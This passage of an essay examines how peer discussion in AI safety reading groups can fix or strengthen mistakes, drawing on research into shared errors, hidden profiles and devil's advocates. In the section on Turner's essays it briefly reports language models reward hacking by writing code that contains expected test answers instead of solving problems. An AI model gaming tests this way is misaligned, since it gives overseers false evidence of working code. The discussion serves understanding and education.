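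Groups had particular trouble with invalid arguments whose conclusions everyone believed, such as "All flowers need water, roses need water, so roses are flowers." On the factual task, individuals judged 51% of these arguments correctly and groups 44%. The drop could be due to chance, but there was no sign of improvement. When all members accept an argument's conclusion, they have little reason to look for a flaw in it, even if they have been told to ignore whether the conclusion is true.

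Peers may be better at finding such flaws when they can test a claim against examples. Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead (1991), in *Collective Versus Individual Induction*, asked groups of four, and sets of four people working separately, to infer rules from examples. The groups did about as well as the second-best individual at finding the correct rule, and as well as the best individual at rejecting rules that could not be right. This is encouraging for critique, because a member can refute a general claim with one counterexample but would need much more to establish it.

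### What students say to each other

All these benefits depend on people exchanging reasons. In a study published in 2011, James and Willoughby recorded 361 conversations about clicker questions on astronomy. According to The Teaching Professor, a publication for university teachers, only 38% went as teachers had imagined, with students discussing at least one of the options and choosing an answer that reflected what they had said. More than a third contained no meaningful exchange of ideas. In some of these, a student said that an answer "sounded good". In others, somebody proposed an answer with a weak reason and the rest agreed, or everyone admitted to having no idea and guessed. Other conversations involved ideas that weren't among the options, including misunderstandings that the teacher hadn't anticipated.

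Tullis and Goldstone cite a more favourable study, in which Knight and colleagues found that over three quarters of statements in upper-level biology discussions involved an exchange of claims and supporting reasons. The two results aren't directly comparable, because one study counted conversations and the other counted statements. Still, advanced students plausibly have more knowledge to draw on when they argue.

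In the astronomy classes, students were more likely to go along with someone else's answer, even if they disagreed, when right answers earned more credit than wrong ones. They discussed the alternatives more when every answer earned the same credit. Ungraded AI safety groups should have less of this problem, but they don't make everyone choose an answer before talking, as these classes did. In a typical paper discussion, a member who has misunderstood the method can listen for an hour without saying what they think it is, so nobody will know there is anything to correct.

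### Which questions in an AI safety session have demonstrable answers

The researchers in these experiments knew the answers to the questions. An AI safety session usually includes both questions with known answers and questions that nobody can answer with certainty.

How a training method works is normally demonstrable. Suppose the group is discussing reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to make a language model more helpful, and a member thinks that people score every answer the model writes during training. In the standard method, people compare a sample of answers, and developers train a second model (the reward model) to predict those preferences and do the scoring. Anyone who understands this can point to the relevant paragraph or ask how people could read that many answers. The group accepts the paper as the authority on its own method, the information is in the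 reading, and the explanation takes two minutes. The remaining risk is that a newcomer doesn't know enough to follow the explanation and agrees out of politeness.

Other questions are partly demonstrable. A member might claim that a model with a two-hour time horizon could complete a twenty-hour project by splitting it into ten two-hour tasks. Another can reply that if the model completes each task half the time, its chance of completing all ten is 0.5^10, or about 0.1%. That follows if every task has to succeed at the first attempt and success on one doesn't affect the next. But the first member can answer that the model could check its work and try again. The group can't settle how often the model would notice its own mistakes through discussion unless someone knows of a suitable experiment.

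A question about how likely a threat is, such as whether an AI system will deliberately deceive its developers within the next ten years, meets fewer of Laughlin and Ellis's conditions. One member may start from laboratory tests of deception, and another from how often past warnings about new technologies came true, so they don't share a system for judging answers, though neither is making an obvious mistake. The reading doesn't contain the answer, and a member whose estimate happened to be the best could not prove it to the others.

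Peers can still find faults within such an estimate. Suppose someone argues that the threat requires three things to happen, gives each a 70% chance once the earlier ones have happened, and puts the overall risk at 60%. Another member can show that the three numbers multiply to about 34%. This corrects the reasoning but doesn't show whether 70% was sensible. If the group tries to agree on that number, the majority or the most confident member may well decide it. In Koriat's experiments, discussion amplified the most common answer even when it was wrong, and the questions there also gave people little to argue about.

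A teacher who writes a clicker question knows that it has an answer, but members of a reading group often have to work out whether their question has one. They can get this wrong in either direction. A group may spend an hour trying to settle the probability of a catastrophe by argument, then treat a disagreement about what the reward model does as a difference of opinion and move on without checking the paper.

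## When discussion among peers strengthens a shared mistake

Members of a group can speak openly, give reasons and listen to each other, and still end a discussion further from the truth than they began. This can happen when everyone reasons from the same misleading premise, such as a badly worded definition or a rule of thumb that usually works but fails in this case.

### Condorcet's theorem and its reverse

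In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, proved a theorem about majority votes. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and every voter has the same probability *p* of choosing the correct one. Suppose the voters are also independent, so that knowing whether one is right gives you no information about whether the others are. If *p* is above one half, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and in a very large group it is almost certain to be right.

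With seven voters, the majority is right if at least four of them are. The probability of this is the sum of C(7, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(7 − *k*) for *k* = 4, 5, 6 and 7, where *p* is the probability that each voter is right and C(7, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* voters out of seven. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 71% of the time. With 101 such voters, this rises to about 98%.

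The theorem also works in reverse. If each voter is right 40% of the time, the majority is right 29% of the time with seven voters and about 2% of the time with 101. Adding voters makes the group more likely to give whichever answer its members already tended to give.

Opinions are easiest to keep independent when people give them in private. At a livestock fair in the early twentieth century, about 800 people wrote down guesses of an ox's weight, and Francis Galton found that their average was more accurate than the winning guess. Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2012), in *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition*, retell this story and caution that opinions in real groups often aren't independent.

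According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), voters can be dependent even if they never speak to each other, because they share evidence, concepts and methods. If one member of a reading group has misunderstood a passage, that is some evidence that the passage is unclear, so the other members are more likely to have misunderstood it too.

Suppose a reading is clear on 70% of the questions that a group discusses and misleading on the other 30%. Each member is right 75% of the time where the reading is clear and 25% of the time where it misleads, or 60% overall, as before. If seven members vote, the majority will be right on 93% of the clear questions but only 7% of the misleading ones, or 67% overall. That is only slightly below the 71% for independent voters, but adding members can never raise it above 70%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the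 general rule that a very large group is right about as often as its shared evidence points towards the truth, plus half the time when the evidence points neither way.

These calculations are about votes, but people in a discussion can change their minds. Even so, according to the same encyclopedia entry, groups whose members have similar sources are likely to gain little from talking, because they already know and think similar things. Experiments by Asher Koriat, a psychologist at the University of Haifa, suggest that discussion can also make such groups' judgments worse.

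### Why people who share a mistake feel sure of it

Confident people are usually right more often than unsure people, as Tullis and Goldstone's students were. Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, argues that this is only because most people are right about most questions, and that confidence tracks how common an answer is, whether or not it is true. When two people disagree about whether the capital of Australia is Canberra or Sydney, the more confident one is more likely to be wrong, because Sydney is the more common answer.

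He calls questions like the Australian one "consensually wrong", meaning that most people get them wrong when answering alone. He proposes that people answer a question by recalling a few clues from a pool shared by those with similar experience. They choose the answer that most of these clues favour, and feel more confident the more the clues agree. For the Australian question, much of what comes to mind (Sydney's size, its opera house) points to the wrong city.

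Suppose, as a made-up example, that 70% of the available clues favour the wrong answer, and each person recalls five clues and goes with the majority of them. About 84% of people will answer wrongly. Of those, 20% will have recalled five clues that all agree, compared with 1.5% of the people who answer correctly. The people who are wrong will therefore tend to feel surer, even though everyone has used the same method. If three people then honestly share 15 separate clues and go with the majority, their chance of being wrong rises from 84% to 95%.

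Koriat tested part of this account without letting anyone talk. People judged alone which of two irregular lines was longer, or which of two shapes was larger, and rated their confidence. He then formed simulated pairs and gave each pair the answer of its more confident member, after adjusting for differences in people's overall confidence. On questions that most people got right, the pairs were right 85.9% of the time, compared with 82.5% for their better members. On questions that most people got wrong, the pairs were right 19.9% of the time, compared with 26.6% for their better members.

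Taking the *less* confident answer on those questions would have given 31.9%, but a group can do this only if it already knows which questions most people get wrong.

### What happened when real pairs talked

The simulation assumed that the more confident person always gets their way. In a real conversation, one person might raise a doubt that makes both reconsider, so Koriat, in *When Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2015), tested pairs of students who talked to each other. Forty pairs compared irregular lines, and another forty judged statements about geography. The students answered alone, discussed each question until they agreed on a joint answer, and each rated their confidence again.

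One of the statements was "Lima, Peru is west of Miami, Florida". This is false because South America lies so much further east than North America that Lima is east of Miami. Many people believe the statement because they picture South America directly below North America, with Lima on the west coast and Miami on the east. If both members of a pair picture the map this way, describing it to each other won't correct the mistake.

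| Questions | Right alone | Right after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Lines, most people right | 82% | 86% |
| Lines, most people wrong | 33% | 28% |
| Geography, most people right | 79% | 89% |
| Geography, most people wrong | 34% | 21% |

(The 86% and 28% for lines follow from averages that Koriat reports.)

Discussion also made people more confident in their mistakes. When pairs agreed on a wrong answer to a line question that most people get wrong, their average confidence rose from 72 out of 100 before discussion to 80 afterwards. For geography questions of this kind, it rose from 80 to 84. A member therefore leaves such a discussion more likely to be wrong than before and less likely to check their answer.

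Agreement alone seems to have been enough to raise confidence. Pairs who had chosen the same line talked for about six seconds on average and never changed their answer, yet their confidence, across right and wrong answers, rose from 75 to 83. A partner's agreement is good evidence if they reached the answer from different clues, but it adds almost nothing if both people used the same clue.

When the two people in a pair disagreed, the more confident person's answer won 58% of the time for lines and 65% for geography, so the pairs did not simply defer to whoever was surer. Across both experiments, always choosing the more confident answer would have given 31% correct on the questions most people got wrong, but the real pairs scored about 25%, so something in the conversations made their answers worse. Koriat suspects that faulty arguments for the wrong answer can be convincing, but he didn't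 report what the students said to each other, so this is a guess.

Some of the drop in accuracy remained when the students answered the geography questions alone again. They got 26% of the consensually wrong ones right, compared with 34% before the discussion. No comparison group answered repeatedly without talking, so some of this change may have had nothing to do with the discussion. But Koriat notes that repeating the questions had little systematic effect on accuracy in his earlier experiments.

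The results come from only 15 two-option questions that most people get wrong. The students couldn't measure the lines, open an atlas or prove an answer by reasoning. Some counted a line's segments, but a line with more segments isn't necessarily longer. They also had to agree on an answer, whereas a reading group can end a call still disagreeing. Koriat thinks social pressure might make larger groups strengthen the common answer even more, but he tested only pairs.

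Research on other judgements gives mixed results. Koriat cites a 2010 study by Buehler and colleagues in which groups made even less realistic predictions about their plans than individuals did. This may matter to members who review each other's project timetables. But in one of Koriat's own earlier experiments, people tended to overestimate how likely an outcome was under a given condition, and talking in pairs reduced this overestimation more than any other method he tried.

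### Why the same kind of discussion can help

Discussion can help a group even when most of its members start out wrong. Only 22% of students solved Trouche and colleagues' puzzle about Paul and Linda alone, a lower success rate than the 34% on the geography questions that most people got wrong in Koriat's study. After discussion, most students solved the puzzle.

The main difference is that the puzzle has a demonstrable answer. A student who correctly believes that Lima is east of Miami can say little more than "I remember it that way", and their partner's memory seems just as reliable. Whether an answer is demonstrable also depends on what the group has available. With an atlas, the geography question would be easier to settle than the puzzle.

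Looking up the answer only helps if someone thinks to do it. Koriat reported that his then-unpublished work suggested people can't tell which questions are misleading, even when warned that some are. A group is most likely to look something up when two members disagree, so it is least likely to check a mistake that everyone shares. Massolo and Traversi's students had a similar problem with invalid arguments whose conclusions they all believed.

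It also matters whether anyone in the group starts with the right answer. If each of seven members independently has a 22% chance of being right, there is an 82% chance that at least one of them is. If they have all read the same misleading explanation and each has only a 5% chance, the chance that at least one is right falls to 30%. In the other 70% of groups, someone would have to work out the answer during the conversation.

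People of similar ability can still make different mistakes. Bahrami and colleagues describe an experiment in which pairs had to spot which of two briefly shown displays contained an odd patch. Pairs with similar eyesight for the task did better together than their better member did alone, while very unequal pairs did not. The displays were hard to see, so the two people probably often made mistakes on different trials. The Cambridge organisers who matched cohorts by knowledge and experience may therefore have done no harm where members had learned from different sources. Shared mistakes become a problem when people at a similar level have also learned the same material from the same texts.

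### Groups that read one curriculum

No known study has measured whether a common curriculum leads AI safety groups to share mistakes, or whether discussion then strengthens those mistakes. The idea that both happen is an inference from Koriat's experiments and from what the groups read.

Groups that use the same curriculum share its gaps and any unclear explanations. A commenter on *How educational courses help build fields*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, said that a newer version of BlueDot's course had dropped agent foundations, the theoretical study of what it means for a system to have goals and make decisions. Participants who learned about AI safety only from that version might all overlook an objection from this area without realizing that anything was missing.

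A shared reading list is useful, though. Members need a common source to settle what a term means, and if everyone had read something different, the group might spend the whole call explaining basics. Members also bring knowledge from elsewhere, so a lawyer and a programmer who have read the same article will probably recall different things when someone asks whether its proposal would work.

Newcomers can also have similar ideas without a curriculum. In *Most People Start With The Same Few Bad Ideas* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth, who posts as johnswentworth, guessed that about 75% of newcomers from machine learning first suggest some version of "train an AI to help with aligning AI". He argued that funding many newcomers in the hope that a few succeed works best if their bets are independent, and he thinks they mostly aren't. A cohort that wants varied objections has the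 same problem if its members start with the same ideas.

### Misreadings that researchers have described

Researchers have publicly complained about several misunderstandings of alignment ideas. They usually attribute these to "many people" without measuring how many, and some of the people they mean are experts. Their examples still help show when a peer could find the mistake from the assigned reading.

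One example comes from reinforcement learning, in which developers score what a system does and an algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score is called reward. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argued that reward shapes how a system behaves but doesn't thereby become its goal. A system rewarded for finishing tasks may come to pursue finished tasks, or something else that went along with reward in training. The mistake is to conclude that a system trained this way must want reward. Turner wrote that many people seemed to expect this of very capable systems.

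In this case, checking the text could reinforce the mistake. Turner quotes a textbook that defines reinforcement learning as learning how to act "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal". If the group had been assigned that definition, a member with the mistaken view could read it out as proof. A careful peer might ask whether "maximize" describes the training process or what the trained system is trying to do, but couldn't find the answer in that sentence. Any member could point to the distinction if the group had been assigned Turner's essay instead.

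People disagree about how common the mistake was. A reply titled *I think fewer other people were making this mistake than you expect* predicted that researchers in the field would mostly give sensible answers if asked in clear terms.

Readers have since misunderstood Turner's essay too. Language models sometimes "reward hack", for instance by writing code that contains the expected test answers instead of solving the problem. In a later essay, *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner complains that people take this as proof that he was wrong. In his view, a model that cheats on a test has found an unintended way to score well, which doesn't show that it values the score for its own sake. He admits that he nearly made the same mistake and drafted a post conceding that some of his predictions had failed.

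A peer could correct this misreading by citing the 2022 essay, which defines a "reward optimizer" as a system that would reliably choose getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. Copying out test answers isn't enough to show that preference. In a note added in 2023, Turner also limited the essay to one family of training methods. But people who know only the title or a summary could easily agree that reward hacking refutes the essay. Correcting the misreading doesn't show that Turner was right, either. He now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, partly because language models already have the concept of reward before reinforcement learning begins. A commenter on the later essay doubted that his distinction was a natural one.

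Another misunderstanding is that every alignment failure is clearly either "outer" or "inner". *Outer vs inner misalignment* roughly defines outer alignment as specifying a reward that captures what people want, and inner alignment as getting the trained system to act on it, but warns that the distinction is hard to pin down. *On the confusion between inner and outer misalignment* gives the example of an AI that earns points for answering questions, so it kidnaps people and forces them to ask easy ones. You could call this an outer failure, because the reward should have penalised kidnapping, or an inner failure, because the reward was fine for answering questions and the system generalised badly from it.

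*Pop quiz* attributes much of the ambiguity to the difficulty of knowing what reward developers would have given in a situation that never came up in training. A syllabus may not raise this difficulty. MIT's *Week 3*, a session outline for a student course, describes inner alignment as a problem that can arise even when the training objective is correct, but students still need some way to decide whether an objective is correct.

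Peers may realise that the definition allows both answers if one says "outer", another says "inner", and each has to justify their answer from the definition. If they all say "outer", they will probably move on. Even disagreement can stay hidden for a long time when people use the same words. In *Levels of goals and alignment*, a participant in Refine, a programme for new alignment researchers, described being confused by other people's examples of inner misalignment, then finding out much later that "we were never on the same page at all".

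It would be harder for the group to question whether alignment should be divided this way at all. *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem* (2023), a notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, summarises another essay by Turner, which argues that the usual strategy built on this division adds unnecessary difficulties and assumptions. Students whose reading assumes the division could think of this objection themselves, but nothing in the text would prompt them to.

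The last example is the newcomer's plan to have AI systems help with alignment. Wentworth calls it a bad idea, but Evan Hubinger, who facilitated one of the first two cohorts of the Cambridge course, disagreed in a comment. He thinks the various versions are reasonable research directions, and that the mistake is to treat "entire research topics" as if they were solutions. A peer can ask "What would you do first, and what result would make you give up?" without knowing who is right. If the author has no answer, they probably have a topic but not yet a plan. But if most of the cohort arrived with the same idea, they may be more interested in improving it than in asking whether it is a plan.

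Wentworth also describes a common mistake among newcomers, who answer an objection by saying that the particular failure raised isn't very likely, without asking what other failures might have the same cause. A peer who makes the same mistake would accept that reply. The assigned reading could help by giving several examples of one underlying problem, but a single example might encourage people to argue about its probability.

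Despite all this, Wentworth recommends that newcomers work in groups of peers who look for holes in each other's plans, rather than rely on someone whose judgement they would hesitate to question. In the summer of 2022 he trained about a dozen people in MATS, a mentoring programme for alignment researchers, and had them argue in teams and practise finding problems with their own ideas. He thought this saved the typical participant about three years, but he called the estimate very tentative and had no comparison group. The participants also did set exercises in finding faults and received a few days of intensive feedback from Wentworth, which an ordinary discussion group may not offer.

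## Why members keep objections to themselves

Koriat's pairs often had no better answer to offer each other. In other discussions, someone has the right objection but doesn't raise it, or raises it and nobody takes it up. The call ends in agreement either way, so members can't easily tell which happened.

Members may not raise an objection because they don't realise that they know something the others don't. They may assume that a famous author or a confident member has already thought of the problem. They may also want the others to like them or recommend them for a job.

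### Facts that only one member has

Suppose a reading group is deciding whether to build its summer project on a new paper. One member couldn't get the paper's code to run. Another noticed that the answer key for the test questions has some errors. A third knows that the company behind the paper's model is about to withdraw it. Everyone likes the paper's idea, and each of the three thinks the problem they found is minor, so they don't mention it. Together the problems would make the project fail, but each member knows about only one.

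Psychologists call a decision a hidden profile when the best choice is clear from everything the group knows but not from what any one member knows. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, tested whether groups could find the best choice by talking.

The researchers invented three candidates for student president and wrote 16 facts about each. Candidate A had eight positive facts, four neutral and four negative. B and C each had four positive, eight neutral and four negative, so A was the best choice. Each student read the descriptions alone, recorded a preference, handed the descriptions back and then met in a group of four to choose a candidate.

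In some groups, everyone had read all the facts. In others, each member had read all four of A's negative facts but only two of its eight positive ones, and all four of B's positive facts but only one of its four negative ones. Stasser and Titus distributed the facts so that each group as a whole still had all of them. In a third set of groups, half the members had read descriptions that favoured B and the other half descriptions that favoured C.

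| What members had read | Members preferring A before discussion | Members preferring A afterwards | Groups choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 67% | 85% | 83% |
| Part, favouring B | 25% | 20% | 24% |
| Part, split between B and C | 21% | 17% | 12% |

Members of the groups with partial descriptions had the most to learn from talking, yet they ended up slightly less likely to prefer A. Only seven of these 38 groups chose A, and in all seven, at least two members had preferred A from the start.

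This can happen without anyone hiding anything. Suppose, for illustration, that each member who knows a fact has a 30% chance of mentioning it. A fact that all four members know then has a 76% chance of coming up (1 − 0.7^4), compared with 30% for a fact that only one member knows. In the groups steered towards B, members would hear on average 2.4 of A's positive facts and 3.0 of its negative ones, but 3.0 of B's positive facts and only 1.2 of its negative ones. Stasser and Titus argue that people also tend to recall and mention facts that support the candidate they already prefer, which would worsen the imbalance.

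Later experiments have mostly found the same thing. Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 of them in a 2012 meta-analysis. It found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision with a hidden profile than when all members had the same information, according to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, which used the same kind of task. It also found that groups tended to decide better when they pooled more of the facts that only one member had (a correlation of 0.56), according to *'I've Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!'* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021).

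Sharing a relevant fact doesn't always change people's minds. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt, in *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, gave people part of the information about some job candidates, then had them read the record of a discussion in which every fact came out. They still hardly ever found the best candidate. They had already formed a preference and judged the new facts in light of it. A member of a reading group may therefore raise a serious problem, hear "good point", and watch the others carry on as before.

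These experimenters arranged the facts to mislead people, and nobody knows how often a real reading group has a hidden profile. Its members have all read the same paper and often don't have to decide anything. But the others can't learn from the reading what a member knows from a job, another paper or a failed attempt to run the code.

### Assuming that somebody cleverer has checked

A student who ran Oxford's AI safety group for a year later listed deferring to others as one of their mistakes. They kept the previous year's plan without examining it much, partly because this was easier and partly because they felt that smarter people had already worked it out. They later thought there was less expertise to defer to than they had assumed, since organisers had tried few different approaches to building AI safety groups.

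The organiser also kept quiet about their own doubts. After about a month they no longer felt excited about what the group was doing, but they found it very hard to tell the others because it felt like a personal failure. They now think being more open and narrowing the group's plans would have been better for everyone.

This is one person's account, and it concerns running a club rather than judging research, but a newcomer who sees a gap in a well-known laboratory's paper could reason the same way. The authors are experts and colleagues have presumably checked their work, so the newcomer concludes that the gap is only a misreading. That is often true, but asking about the gap would then clear up the misunderstanding, and if the newcomer turned out to be right, everyone else would learn something.

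It is also easy to defer to a group. In *University EA Groups Need Fixing* (2023), a former president of Columbia University's effective altruism group describes a retreat he attended a few months after getting involved, where almost everyone told him that AI safety was the most important cause. He knew too little to respond, so he nodded and occasionally said "that makes sense". After each conversation he reminded himself not to change his mind too much, but he had no time to look up counterarguments, and he went home convinced.

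Agreement also made the pairs in Koriat's research more confident, and a newcomer at a retreat usually can't tell whether everyone there got their opinions from the same few articles.

### Wanting to belong or to be recommended

The former president also found that people approved when he agreed with them. He didn't need to give reasons for calling himself a longtermist (someone who gives great weight to the interests of people in the far future) or for caring about AI safety, but people expected him to justify his later doubts.

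He thinks he did something similar to newcomers. In the last week of an introductory course, he asked five participants which problem was most pressing. Two said AI safety, two said global health and one said climate change. Neither of the two who chose AI safety had a background in AI. He encouraged those two to apply for conferences and advanced programmes instead of examining their reasons, and he didn't follow up with the other three.

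His essay is about effective altruism groups, which introduce students to several causes and where AI had become the popular choice. One commenter had left a group at another university after an "almost identical" experience, and felt sure they would have got funding if they had lied about prioritising AI safety. Another remembered a newcomer who said they "should" believe AI safety was the top cause, but who turned out to favour mental health.

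Others disagreed. An organiser at the University of Waterloo in Canada had seen none of this. The group there supported student projects such as a cheap air purifier, ran no introductory course and paid nobody. The head of the university groups team at the Centre for Effective Altruism shared the concern about poor reasoning. But she said her team most often declined to support a group because its organisers agreed with the ideas without understanding the arguments. Her own student group had been sceptical about everything.

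One commenter pointed out that two people out of five is weak evidence of groupthink, and suggested that a better test is whether people can explain their beliefs in their own words. The former president also suspected he had overestimated how much facilitators influence people, since those who stay may already have held similar views.

Several commenters said that experienced people had pressed them for reasons even when the two agreed. One thought that group leaders and other students were more likely to let weak reasoning pass, at least when it led to the popular conclusion. If this is typical, people may find it easier to agree without understanding in a group of peers than in a conversation with an expert. This fits a 2014 experiment by Mojzisch and colleagues, cited by Nicholson and colleagues, in which people rated a discussion partner more favourably when the partner mentioned facts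 that supported what they themselves preferred.

People usually join an AI safety group because they already think the subject matters, so the unpopular opinion there might be that a fashionable research method is hopeless, or that most members overestimate the danger. The group may also offer career opportunities. At a workshop of about 15 organisers of AI safety student groups, everyone who voted thought that groups should be selective about membership and hold some events for members only. Organisers also see directing students to jobs in the field as a large part of a club's purpose. A student who hopes for a recommendation may decide not to argue with the person who could write it. A good objection might impress the organiser more, but the student can't know this unless the organiser makes it clear.

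Online courses may reduce the pressure. A facilitator of the Centre for Effective Altruism's online programme thought participants could defend their opinions more easily there because they had no community to impress. This is only one person's impression, and participants in an AI safety course may still be hoping for jobs.

### Writing before talking

Oxford's effective altruism group once ran a weekly reading group on AI governance. Its syllabus had nine topics with two or three readings each, which took about two hours a week. Members wrote notes in a shared document as they read, then met for an hour to summarise each text and discuss their notes.

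Five people, including the organiser, came nearly every week. The organiser reported that members generally seemed to be forming their own views and were happy to criticise the readings. One member decided not to pursue a career in AI governance because they didn't think they were exceptionally well suited to it. The organiser counted this as a success, which at least suggests that members didn't have to become keener on the field.

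The notes probably helped. A member who has written down an objection doesn't have to remember it or wait for an opening, and the others can ask about it. But the organiser had recruited from people who had finished the group's advanced course, and these few keen members might have criticised the readings without the notes.

Writing notes before a discussion does little good if nobody then uses them. Stasser and Titus's students also wrote down everything they could remember before they talked, and most of the groups with partial descriptions still chose the wrong candidate. However, according to a 2004 review by Wittenbaum and colleagues, summarised in PsyBlog's *Why Groups Fail to Share Information Effectively*, people who try to recall relevant information before a meeting are more likely to mention facts that only they know.

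It also matters what members write and when the others see it. Nicholson and colleagues describe experiments by Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt in which 61% of people solved a hidden profile when they didn't know the others' preferences, but only 28% did when they had been told them. In face-to-face groups, 40% solved it if they exchanged facts first, compared with 7% if they exchanged preferences first. A shared document that members can read while they write could therefore spread the first person's verdict. Members could avoid this by writing privately, pasting in their notes at the same time, and discussing facts and objections before anyone gives an overall opinion.

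Many members won't write anything at home. An organiser in Buenos Aires noticed that most participants read the material but almost nobody did the exercises. At the organisers' workshop, nine people thought that introductory groups should do the reading during the session, and two disagreed. Members could write silently for five minutes after the reading.

### Asking what each member alone knows

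Asking "Does anyone have anything to add?" is a poor way to find a hidden profile, because members have to guess which of their facts are new to the others. Stasser and Titus told every student that the others in the group might have different information, but most groups whose members had partial descriptions still failed to find the hidden profile.

Telling members more specifically who knows what seems to help. Nicholson and colleagues list a 1995 experiment by Stasser, Stewart and Wittenbaum among those that improved both information sharing and the final decision. In *Improving deliberation*, Collins describes the method as assigning roles, such as calling one member an expert, so that everyone knows that person has something to contribute.

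An AI safety group can draw out what particular members know by asking them direct questions. It might ask a former civil servant whether a regulator would have the staff to enforce a proposal, or ask who has tried to run the paper's code. The questions should be narrow, because calling someone "our policy expert" could lead the others to defer to that person on matters they know little about.

Keeping notes and readings open during the call should also help. *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, by Lightle, Kagel and Arkes, gives two further reasons why groups fail at hidden profiles: members have too much to remember, and they remember more of what supports the choice they already favour. Members of a reading group, unlike Stasser and Titus's students, don't have to talk from memory.

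### Assigned and sincere critics

Some groups appoint a devil's advocate, a member whose job is to argue against whatever the others think. A member who wants to fit in can then object because it is their job, but the others can more easily dismiss the objection, since the critic may not believe it.

Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist who studies dissent, describes an experiment on this in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). Each participant considered how much compensation to award in a case and saw arguments that the researchers had written in advance but that seemed to come from three other people. Two of the others agreed with the participant that the award should be low. The third either agreed or argued for a high award. Some participants believed that this dissenter was sincere, and others believed that the experimenter had asked the person to play devil's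 advocate. The dissenter's arguments were identical either way, so only the participant's belief about the dissenter could make a difference. Afterwards participants listed their thoughts about the case.

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) reports that in an earlier comparison of the two, the devil's advocate mostly led people to think of further support for their original opinion. The 2001 study tested three versions of the role, in which participants knew that the critic held the assigned position, knew that the critic didn't, or didn't know either way. Participants came up with more and better solutions after hearing a sincere dissenter than after hearing any of the three devil's advocates.

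*Book Extract*, published in Business Standard from a book on group decisions, argues that devil's advocacy works only when the critic means it. Nemeth and colleagues' results suggest that even sincerity may not be enough once everyone knows the critic was assigned the role. If a member's notes disagree with the rest of the group's, it is probably better to ask them to explain their view than to appoint them as the critic.

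An assigned critic may still be better than none. Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013), in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, found that groups with devil's advocates made better decisions than groups that discussed freely. This doesn't contradict Nemeth, who compared assigned critics with sincere ones. But the groups with devil's advocates also had more personal conflict, and Waddell and colleagues recommend the method only for teams already used to constructive criticism. Conflict is a risk in volunteer groups because members who fall out can stop coming.

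The benefit may also depend on which role members are given. In 2006 Greitemeyer and colleagues had each member of a three-person group argue for a different candidate. According to Nicholson and colleagues, these groups shared more of the information that only one member had, but they did not make better choices.

Nicholson and colleagues tested another approach, in which everyone looks for problems. Groups that had made a hiring decision imagined that it had gone badly wrong, suggested reasons and considered what to do about them. This improved both the exchange of information and the decisions. A reading group could assume that a paper's main result has failed to replicate and ask everyone for the most likely reason, so that nobody has to announce that they doubt the paper.

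Sincere disagreement can help a group even when every member is wrong. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006), 135 three-person groups chose among four job candidates. Groups whose members all started out preferring the same wrong candidate hardly ever chose the best one. Groups whose members started out preferring different wrong candidates chose the best one significantly more often, mainly because they discussed the information more intensively. Groups did better still if one member had favoured the best candidate from the start.

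Stasser and Titus had expected their split groups to benefit in the same way, but those groups chose the best candidate 12% of the time, compared with 24% for the groups steered towards B. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues suspect that giving members different facts only loosely controlled their preferences. The later experiment is the better test because it separated groups by members' actual preferences, though a hiring decision with a known best candidate still differs quite a bit from a discussion of an alignment paper.

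### Mixing members from different fields

Mixing members from different fields is one way to get sincere disagreement without asking anyone to pretend to disagree. *Design and evaluation of a clinical competency committee*, a paper about panels that assess trainee doctors, cites evidence that mixed groups share more unique information and more differing opinions than groups of similar people.

In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth warns that demographic diversity doesn't guarantee diverse views. A philosophy student and an engineering student who have just finished the same introductory course may agree about its arguments. An organiser who wants disagreement could check for it by comparing members' written answers before forming groups.

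Members also have to get used to each other. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale had groups of three work out who had committed a crime. Groups of strangers did best when everyone had the same clues, but groups in which at least two members knew each other did best when some clues had not been given to everyone. The strangers tended to add up their opinions, while the people who knew each other pooled their information. A group whose members know different things may therefore find more problems if the same people meet for several weeks than if the members change every time.

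Mixing also has a practical drawback. The Oxford AI safety organiser wanted a group that would appeal to philosophers, social scientists, economists, engineers and theoretical computer scientists. They later judged that this had been far too ambitious, and that the group had been mediocre for many audiences instead of good for one.

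## How many errors readers catch in papers and drafts

A group whose members voice every objection they have can still miss a mistake that none of them noticed. In most of the experiments described so far, people answered a short question, often with only a few possible answers. Someone reading a paper or a friend's draft has to search several thousand words for errors without knowing whether there are any.

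Researchers can measure how many errors readers catch by planting known mistakes in a text and counting how many the readers report. Some of the largest planted-error tests used reviewers for medical journals. These reviewers usually have far more experience than members of a reading group, so it makes more sense to compare group members with them than with a reader who misses nothing.

### What journal reviewers find

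In 1998, Godlee and colleagues added eight weaknesses to a paper that a general medical journal had accepted. They sent it to 420 reviewers and got 221 reports back. The average report commented on two of the eight. Requiring some reviewers to sign their reports made no difference to how many weaknesses they mentioned. Members of a local group may feel differently about signing, since they will see the author again.

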